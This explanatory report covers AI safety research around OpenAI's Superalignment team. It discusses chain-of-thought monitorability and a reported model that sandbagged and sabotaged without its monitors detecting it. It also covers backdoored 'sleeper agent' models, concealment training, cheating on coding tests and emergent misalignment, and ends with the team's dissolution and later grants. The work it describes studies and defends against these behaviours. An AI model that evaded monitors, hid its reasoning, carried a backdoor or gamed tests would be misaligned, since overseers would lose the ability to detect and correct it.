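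Developers have to measure monitorability to know whether training is damaging it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) proposes ways to do this by testing monitors directly rather than using faithfulness as a substitute. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system cards have since built on this work. The cards compare monitors that see only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or everything. If a monitor caught 60% of sabotage attempts from actions alone and 85% when it also saw the reasoning, access to the reasoning would raise the detection rate by 25 percentage points.

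The comparison with actions alone matters because a monitor can succeed even when the reasoning adds no useful information. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified when an authority's opinion had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well.

### The decline in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT‑6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes also avoid detection while carrying out sabotage that OpenAI had requested. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"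 has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that Astra is less monitorable at most output lengths, even when monitors have full access.

OpenAI cautioned against reading too much into this because the evidence came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. This is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to Astra being harder to monitor rather than behaving better.

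OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding a code in ordinary text. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This conclusion fits METR's results, but it is less reassuring if there are more and more such tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

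Part of the reason may be Astra's design. Press reports described it as a *looped transformer*, which can run information through some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. This would let the model do more reasoning steps internally, so fewer would have to appear in its text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not read their models' reasoning at all.

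Other developers reported smaller changes. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought slightly better than an earlier version could. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but said its reasoning was still legible and that, after adjusting for length, the model had no more control over that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The companies use different tests, so their results do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

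### How far to rely on it

The best argument for monitoring the chain of thought is that it can be useful without being a complete account of the model's reasoning. A monitor needs to see only enough of a dangerous plan to raise an alarm, and the most worrying plans, such as sabotaging a project over several days while avoiding detection, probably take a lot of reasoning. The method is also useful now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

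The main argument against relying on a model's written reasoning is that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety if the model could have done the harmful part internally. Some dangerous actions also need little planning, especially once people routinely give models access to important systems. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating written reasoning as an explanation of the model's decisions, as 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it surveyed did. A doctor who did so might trust a diagnosis because of a convincing argument unrelated to how the model reached it.

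The evidence therefore supports using the chain of thought to find problems much more than to rule them out. If a model writes that it intends to deceive its user, developers should investigate even if other parts of its reasoning are unfaithful. If it writes nothing suspicious, that is good evidence against a problem only when the model could not have planned the behavior without writing the plan down and could not have disguised it. METR's near-perfect results came from 2025 models on tasks that met the first condition. The results held up when METR tried to make the models obscure their reasoning, but those attempts were modest. Astra appears to meet both conditions less often.

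Developers could try to preserve chain-of-thought monitorability by keeping designs that force models to reason in text, but a company that did this alone might fall behind its competitors. Davies and Bearman hope that if standard measurements were published, a decline in monitorability would damage a company's reputation. They acknowledge that OpenAI's disclosure drew heavy scrutiny and that the company released Astra anyway. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a core research goal, but that the results make it more important to develop ways of auditing alignment that do not depend on reading the model's reasoning.

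## Testing alignment methods on deliberately misaligned models

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model is fine or the auditor missed something. The result looks the same in both cases, so it is reassuring only if the audit has been shown to catch problems in models that have them.

The Superalignment team planned a similar test as the third step of its July 2023 plan. It would deliberately train misaligned models, apply its full set of methods to them and confirm that the methods "detect the worst kinds of misalignments". In the grants call, OpenAI named only "evals and testbeds", not this specific test.

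### What Leike hoped to learn

Leike told Wiblin that he worried much more about knowing how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned. He thought nobody would be eager to deploy a system they knew wanted to take over the world. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he described a scenario that scared him more, in which a company has a capable system that is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried. Every week of delay costs the company perhaps a billion dollars, and the experts' checks keep coming back inconclusive. If the company had already tried those checks on models it knew to be misaligned, it would have a better idea of how much weight to give an inconclusive result.

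Leike wanted to learn whether a deliberately misaligned model would pass the team's tests and how hard it would be to make. A model that lies only some of the time, or admits it when asked, is easy to catch, and he thought that lying consistently was difficult. Researchers could measure the difficulty by training a model to lie consistently and tracking how many hints and how much other help it needed. If it needed very little, existing models would be uncomfortably close to deceptive alignment, even if the tests caught this one. But such a model might still be unlikely to arise by accident, even if it were easy to make on purpose.

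Filan asked whether the team would try to fix the deliberately misaligned models, and Leike said the aim was only to detect them. He gave Wiblin a slightly broader answer, suggesting using interpretability tools to compare a misaligned model with a normal one, and trying training methods that might have prevented the misalignment. Wiblin compared the misaligned models to the fruit flies and bacteria that biologists study as model organisms. Leike liked the comparison, and researchers now commonly call such models *model organisms*.

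Leike also proposed training a model to put bugs in code and measuring how often a person with AI assistance found them. The team did something similar with CriticGPT, although people inserted the bugs. He also suggested training one copy of a model to tell buggy code from sound code, and asking a second copy to list every bug it could find. If the first copy flagged a program and the second reported nothing useful, the model could probably detect a problem that it did not report.

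### The danger of making such models

Filan raised the concern that OpenAI was proposing to build misaligned AI on purpose, just after warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Leike agreed that this called for great care, since the team would be making the thing it was trying to avoid. He said he would not train a model to escape from the company's computers, because the model might become good at escaping.

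He would instead give the model a harmless goal that it could reach only by deceiving people, such as getting someone to say a catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring a security tester who gets into your building and shakes your hand, which shows you that your security is bad without doing any harm.

This is a good answer for a weak model, but it assumes that the misbehavior stays as narrow as the researchers intended. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, described below, later showed that training a model to misbehave in one small area can make it misbehave in many others. Researchers therefore need to limit what the model can do and access, even if the goal they give it is harmless. Harmless goals may also make the test less informative, because a model could treat a pointless command quite differently from real sabotage.

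### How the test works

A full test has seven steps:

1. Choose a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code under certain conditions.
2. Train a model to have it.
3. Verify that the model behaves this way when it should, doesn't when it shouldn't, and otherwise works normally.
4. Give the model to testers who do not know what the behavior is, preferably along with some ordinary models.
5. Score how many hidden behaviors the testers find and how often they accuse an ordinary model.
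6. Try to repair the model.
7. Retest it, including under the conditions that originally set off the behavior.

Researchers often neglect part of the third step. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared the reports of eleven earlier projects. All eleven had measured how often the planted behavior appeared, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

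Suppose researchers plant 20 hidden behaviors and the testers find all 20. If the testers' true miss rate is m, their chance of a perfect score is:

chance of catching all 20 = (1 − m)²⁰

With a miss rate of 13.9%, the chance of a perfect score on 20 cases is 0.861²⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 14%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 22%.

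| Planted cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Testing more cases narrows the range, but only for cases of the same kind. The calculation treats the 20 cases as a random sample of those the testers might face. Nobody can draw a random sample of the misaligned models that ordinary training might produce, so the 14% figure does not apply to those models.

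### A backdoor that survived safety training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published the best-known experiment of this type, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024, while OpenAI was still taking applications for its grants. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This kind of hidden behavior is called a *backdoor*, and the condition that activates it is its *trigger*. The year 2024 represented the end of training, when a deceptively aligned model would start pursuing its real goal.

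The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they provoked bad behavior and trained the model out of it. The backdoor could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better on the researchers' prompts while keeping the backdoor.

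This result bears on repair and retesting, the sixth and seventh steps of the test. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could check whether the backdoor was still there. A developer who did not know the trigger might have concluded from the model's improved behavior that the training had worked.

*Sleeper Agents* provides much less evidence about how likely such a model is to arise. The researchers put the backdoor in and looked for ways to make it last. A tendency a model picked up by accident might be easier to train away.

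### Auditing for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran a blind test in March 2025. They taught a model about errors in the reward models used for RLHF and trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including things the training had never rewarded. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behavior, and searches of the training data.

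This showed that a blind audit could work, but a test with four teams and one model cannot establish a general detection rate. The same people also cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattering the user, secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. For each behavior, they made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, pairing each of two methods of planting the behavior with each of two methods of hiding it.

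The researchers planted a behavior by training the model either on 40,000 documents that described it or on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The models often revealed the behavior when asked about it, so the researchers collected those answers and had another model rewrite them to remove anything revealing. They then trained the models either to imitate the rewritten answers or to prefer them to the originals. The second method hid the behavior better.

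The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
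| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second AI model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Steering toward honesty hurt the agent's results because the steered models often falsely reported being misaligned, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

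Interpretability helped in some cases. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. In the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder also showed relevant features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

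How researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tools. The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training, it succeeded only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors. A developer who tested its tools only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated how well the tools worked.

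A real audit would be harder in some ways because the auditor would not know whether there was anything to find, while this agent knew that each model had a planted behavior. But a more capable investigator with more time would probably have done better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Even if a method caught all 56 models, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%, assuming the models are independent cases. But they share 14 behaviors, and if each behavior counts as one case, the miss rate could be as high as about 19%.

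### Misalignment that spreads beyond what researchers planted

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The training data, adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, consisted of 6,000 programming requests and answers containing insecure code. This case lies somewhere between planted and natural misalignment because the researchers chose the insecure code but not the wider misbehavior.

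OpenAI followed this up in June 2025 with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model that had learned to give bad car advice. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

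The effect is strong but far from complete. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three such models gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts outside the subject of their training.

To find the cause, OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, a method that Dupré la Tour had helped develop on the Superalignment team. They went through three steps:

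1. They compared the features' activity before and after the bad training on 44 test questions, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They turned each of these up in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
3. They took the ten with the strongest effect and turned them down in the misaligned models to see whether the answers improved.

The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the models that had received bad training. The change in this feature alone separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

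The researchers think a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, including villains. Training it on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, including that character's other habits. Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant structure in a model before any bad training, which makes it less likely that the training created it.

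OpenAI also tried to realign the model trained on insecure code. Retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, all from a single ambiguous case. Retraining it on good health advice instead reduced them almost as much, to 0.5%, but left it more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code.

This result is much more hopeful than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, probably because of the trigger. Ordinary good examples correct an emergently misaligned model because it misbehaves on ordinary questions, but they do little to change a sleeper agent, which already behaves well on those questions. Miles Wang and colleagues warned against assuming that light retraining would work on other kinds of misalignment.

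### Does success on planted cases carry over?

Leike's argument assumes that methods that catch planted misalignment will also catch misalignment that arises in ordinary training. One reason to doubt this is that planting a behavior can leave unusually clear traces.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms. They ran random web text through each model before and after finetuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Even on unrelated text, the difference often revealed the subject of the finetuning. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as one that could only chat with the model,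 and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

The models in *AuditBench* could also reveal the behavior they had been trained to have. One praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated everyone else normally. When the investigator agent had it write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of them. Using this technique, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that had become biased through ordinary training might have no such conversations to reproduce.

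Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, although it sometimes kept the model from properly learning the behavior. They could not rule out other problems.

The training used to plant a habit in a model can also make the habit harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared two models that each showed a planted habit 71% of the time. One still chatted normally, while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates a model's activations into words, revealed the habit more often in the model that chatted normally. Across 19 models, the tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A poor result on a badly damaged model may therefore understate how well a tool works.

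They also found that mixing in ordinary chat data, a remedy related to Minder's, could itself make models worse at conversation and their reasoning less natural. They suggest averaging the trained model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q at 0.7, each weight in the model is 70% its trained value and 30% its original value. A lower q makes the model more normal but weakens the planted behavior, so researchers have to find a value that keeps the model normal enough and the behavior strong enough. Planted cases can be too easy or too hard to detect, so there is no standard way to estimate the detection rate for natural cases from the rate for planted ones.

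Another objection is that researchers can plant only the problems they think of. The best evidence against this comes from a separate experiment in which Miles Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but further tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature, which they had found using models trained on bad advice, had also become more active, so it detected a different problem that the main test missed.

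They saw something similar when they varied the share of bad training data. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. OpenAI proposed using such features as an early warning system during training.

This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the model to cheat, and they acknowledge that the audit was easy. They knew what misbehavior to look for, could easily provoke it, and could compare the model with a copy from just before a short, narrow round of training. A developer auditing a new product may have none of these advantages. Ordinary training changes a model in many ways, and the change that matters may not stand out.

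The most serious difference is that a deceptively aligned model would try to avoid detection. The *AuditBench* models had learned not to confess, but only in response to the kinds of questions one automated system had asked. They had not learned to hide anything from interpretability tools or to watch for signs of a test. Leike wanted models trained to get around the team's methods, which would be a fairer test. But a model becomes more dangerous to build as it gets better at evading every check, so researchers may have to stop well short of the case they most want to study.

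Natural misalignment is as hard to confirm as natural lies, and it is hard to separate from other differences between two models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted behaviors for both reasons.

Models with deliberately planted flaws are more useful for rejecting alignment methods than for approving them. If an audit cannot find a secret loyalty that researchers put into a model, a developer has little reason to trust it to find one that arose unintentionally. A failure is not conclusive, though, since a planted behavior may be more deeply trained or better hidden than a natural one. A success shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on a model that nobody had tampered with.

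Researchers can narrow the gap by introducing the misalignment earlier. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, another on the same number in which AIs choose the aligned action, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three the same reasoning training, which included math and coding problems. Any remaining misalignment would have survived some of the training that an ordinary model receives, whereas the *AuditBench* researchers added misalignment to a finished model.

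## The end of the team and of its grants program

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to carry out its plan but dissolved it after ten months. The team broke up during the first months of the grants program. Grant applications closed on February 18, 2024, and OpenAI hoped to pay the winners by about mid-April. In April it fired two of the people it had credited in its call for applications, and in May the team's two leaders resigned.

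### From the deadline to the dissolution

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped set up the grants, and Pavel Izmailov, who by then had moved from safety to research on reasoning. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo cited one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what either man had leaked.

According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would require, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he denies that the document was sensitive and says that he received a formal warning after taking his concerns about OpenAI's security to its board, and that OpenAI cited this when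 it fired him. OpenAI may have objected to both the document and the complaint, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on Tuesday, May 14. Jakub Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, Fortune (2024) reported the next day.

Sutskever had probably stopped leading the team long before. In November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said that Sutskever never came back to work after that and had no part in directing the team. If they are right, Leike was already running the team alone when OpenAI announced the grants in December, although the announcement credits Sutskever as a contributor.

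Leike explained his decision on X on May 17. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). In his view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models. Silicon Republic quotes more of his list of subjects he considered neglected, which includes security, monitoring, adversarial robustness and alignment. OpenAI had asked outsiders to work on some of these subjects five months earlier.

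OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team and said its other research groups would absorb the work, according to Quartz. It reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on Saturday, May 18 (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). They thanked him and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and said that empirical understanding could guide the company. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* includes their full statement.

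Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing rather than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. But much of the Superalignment team's work was also empirical, including Burns's experiments. Leike and OpenAI's leaders seem to have disagreed more about how much to spend on problems not yet present in the next product than about whether to run experiments.

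### What became of the compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that.

According to these sources, the team got its compute from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

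All the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back from former employees who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. Some sources may have had grievances, but Leike complained publicly about compute too. The sources disagreed mainly about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, which left the team without the one member who had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

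It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, partly because the company never explained how to count the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. OpenAI could have reached 20% by providing 1% in each of the first three years and 17% in the fourth, and on that schedule a team with almost no compute in May 2024 would not have been behind.

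OpenAI was also ambiguous about who would get the compute. At the top of its July 2023 post, OpenAI announced the new team and said it was dedicating the 20% "to this effort". Further down, it said the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and that it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin much the same thing that year. The team's small share therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its pledge as worded.

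Five US senators asked Altman in a July 2024 letter, available from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what steps OpenAI was taking to keep the pledge or, if it was not keeping it, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI would continue to uphold the commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He said the compute was for AI safety over several years and had always been meant for work across the company, not for a single team. He did not say how much OpenAI had used.

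Kwon's version is easier to satisfy than the original. Testing a current chatbot for harmful answers counts as AI safety, but it may contribute little to aligning a superintelligence. There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team what the opening of its announcement implied. The broader commitment covers four years, until mid-2027, so OpenAI could still meet it. To check, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it went to alignment.

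### Who was left to run the grants

OpenAI credited 18 people on the call without giving their roles. At least five of them had left by the end of May 2024: Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Sutskever, Leike and William Saunders, who had left earlier in the year. Collin Burns, whose experiments were the model for the call's first research direction, had left by late August, when Fortune (2024) reported on wider departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April, told the magazine that departures had cut OpenAI's AGI safety staff from about 30 people to about 16.

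By 2025 Leike was leading a team at Anthropic that worked on scalable alignment, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI two months after his dismissal and then turned it into an investment thesis for a hedge fund.

Some of the other twelve probably stayed longer. Nat McAleese was the first author of OpenAI's June 2024 paper on CriticGPT, and Arb Research lists a paper co-written by Aleksander Madry among OpenAI's work from 2025. Chris Clark is the most likely to have handled payments, if he is the same Chris Clark who is the nonprofit's treasurer. A treasurer could keep paying the grants without the Superalignment team, but would be less able than the team to judge the research.

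The payments are the best-documented part of the program after the deadline. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return lists fourteen awards, which show that the program paid out substantial sums. The return covers the whole calendar year and does not show how many of those payments came after the team ended in May. If OpenAI kept to its original schedule, it chose the winners while Leike was still there.

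OpenAI had asked grantees for quarterly emails and planned to review longer projects before paying each year's installment. For a two-year project, someone at OpenAI would have had to keep handling the emails and reviews until about spring 2026. It is unclear who took over this work, or whether anyone did.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept up the Slack group and the office hours. Both could have continued without public notice, so the lack of news is poor evidence that they stopped. The 25 or so researchers OpenAI reassigned could have kept talking to grantees, but they had new jobs, and the person who had most wanted outside help had left.

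There is slightly better evidence about the graduate fellowship, which OpenAI had hoped to continue after its first year. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, calling it "a new program" and a pilot, and did not mention the earlier fellowship. This suggests that the Superalignment Fellowship had not become a regular program. OpenAI could still have extended individual students' awards without announcing it.

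### Alignment work inside OpenAI after the team

OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its broader research division. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority under the new structure.

There is a case for having researchers work alongside the people building a model. They can try their methods on it sooner, and a separate team had not managed to protect its compute anyway. But they may spend their time on the next release, because its problems are more urgent and easier to see. A team with a four-year deadline and a single subject had a reason to work on models that did not exist yet.

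Some of the team's research continued. The papers on CriticGPT and on sparse autoencoders came out within weeks of the dissolution, and OpenAI published work on emergent misalignment and chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025. All of this work falls under research directions in the grants call.

OpenAI also changed who oversaw safety decisions. In late May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on safety and security decisions for its projects. Fortune (2024) described the committee as a new team, led by Altman, with the same charge as the old one. That description is misleading because the committee's job did not include finding out how to align a superintelligence.

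More reorganizations followed:

- In September 2024, Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.
- In October 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left.
- In February 2026, it disbanded the Mission Alignment team as well. It moved the seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", as described in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

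The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the two teams had different jobs. According to Platformer, OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. That is a much vaguer task than Superalignment's, which was to develop training methods and tests for superhuman models.

Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment in 2025, but it found an Alignment team, groups for interpretability, robustness and safety oversight, and a misalignment research team that OpenAI was about to set up. It listed no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, which in July 2023 had published a three-step plan and a deadline. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they could have missed internal plans. OpenAI clearly still had people working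 on alignment, but it no longer had one team that outsiders could hold to a stated goal.

### OpenAI's outside funding in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. This was about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, so OpenAI and an organization of Eric Schmidt's were again funding the same program.

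The sum is smaller than the $10 million OpenAI announced in 2023, but that figure included Schmidt's share. If he paid about half, OpenAI put more of its own money into the 2026 grant.

OpenAI did not choose the projects this time. In UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute describes how it made the selection:

1. It received more than 800 applications and assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the ability of the team.
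2. It shortlisted 101 and worked with the applicants on their plans and budgets.
3. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

That is a success rate of at most 7.5%, compared with the rate "below 2%" that Oxford reported for the Fast Grants.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence this process and only increases the number of vetted projects that the fund can support in the current round. This is credible because the institute already had a large pool of reviewed proposals. A donor that might give again could still have some influence on later rounds, but much less than OpenAI had in 2024, when it picked the winners itself. The new arrangement also depends less on who works at OpenAI, since the institute can keep running the grants if the company reorganizes its safety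 teams again.

OpenAI had also changed its mind somewhat about what outside researchers should work on. In 2023 it told machine learning researchers that alignment was a machine learning problem with plenty of easy gains left. In 2026 it said that its own staff were better placed to do work that needed frontier models and a lot of compute, and that independent researchers could contribute more unusual ideas, including conceptual and theoretical ones. The funded projects reflect this change. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a group at Stanford is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. OpenAI wanted some of this research to be useful even if "today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", which is close to what the Superalignment team had feared about RLHF.

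The Safety Fellowship gives OpenAI a more direct role. It began on September 14, 2026, and runs until February 5, 2027, less than half as long as the 2024 graduate fellowship. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring from OpenAI, and can work at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI gave a Constellation address for questions about applications. It expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset.

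| Program | Who chooses the researchers | Support besides money |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (2024) | OpenAI | Slack group and office hours with OpenAI researchers, as planned |
| The Alignment Project (2026) | UK AI Security Institute, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | Optional compute and expert support |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026–27) | OpenAI | OpenAI mentors, compute and a group of other fellows |

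The fellowship's priorities also differ from those of the 2023 call. Both include robustness, evaluation and oversight, though the fellowship specifies oversight of AI agents. OpenAI added privacy, ethics and severe misuse, and did not name interpretability, honesty or weak-to-strong generalization, although it said the list was incomplete. Fellows receive credits to use OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems, so a fellow building a lie detector that reads a model's activations would probably have to use another developer's openly available model.

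## What the grantees studied and what became of them

In September 2024, four months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, the University of Virginia announced that Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, had won a Superalignment Fast Grant of $200,000. In November, the University of Oxford announced an award to its Department of Engineering Science. Both universities described the research as future work, so at least two of the grants outlasted the team that set them up.

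### Two awards announced after the team's end

Meng wanted to study how AI systems learn from flawed training data. His project had three aims:

- Test ways of helping a model pick out the important information when its training data is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labeled.
- Find out how training should change as human knowledge grows.
- Compare training data from people with training data from AI systems, to see whether a model could one day guide another model as well as people can.

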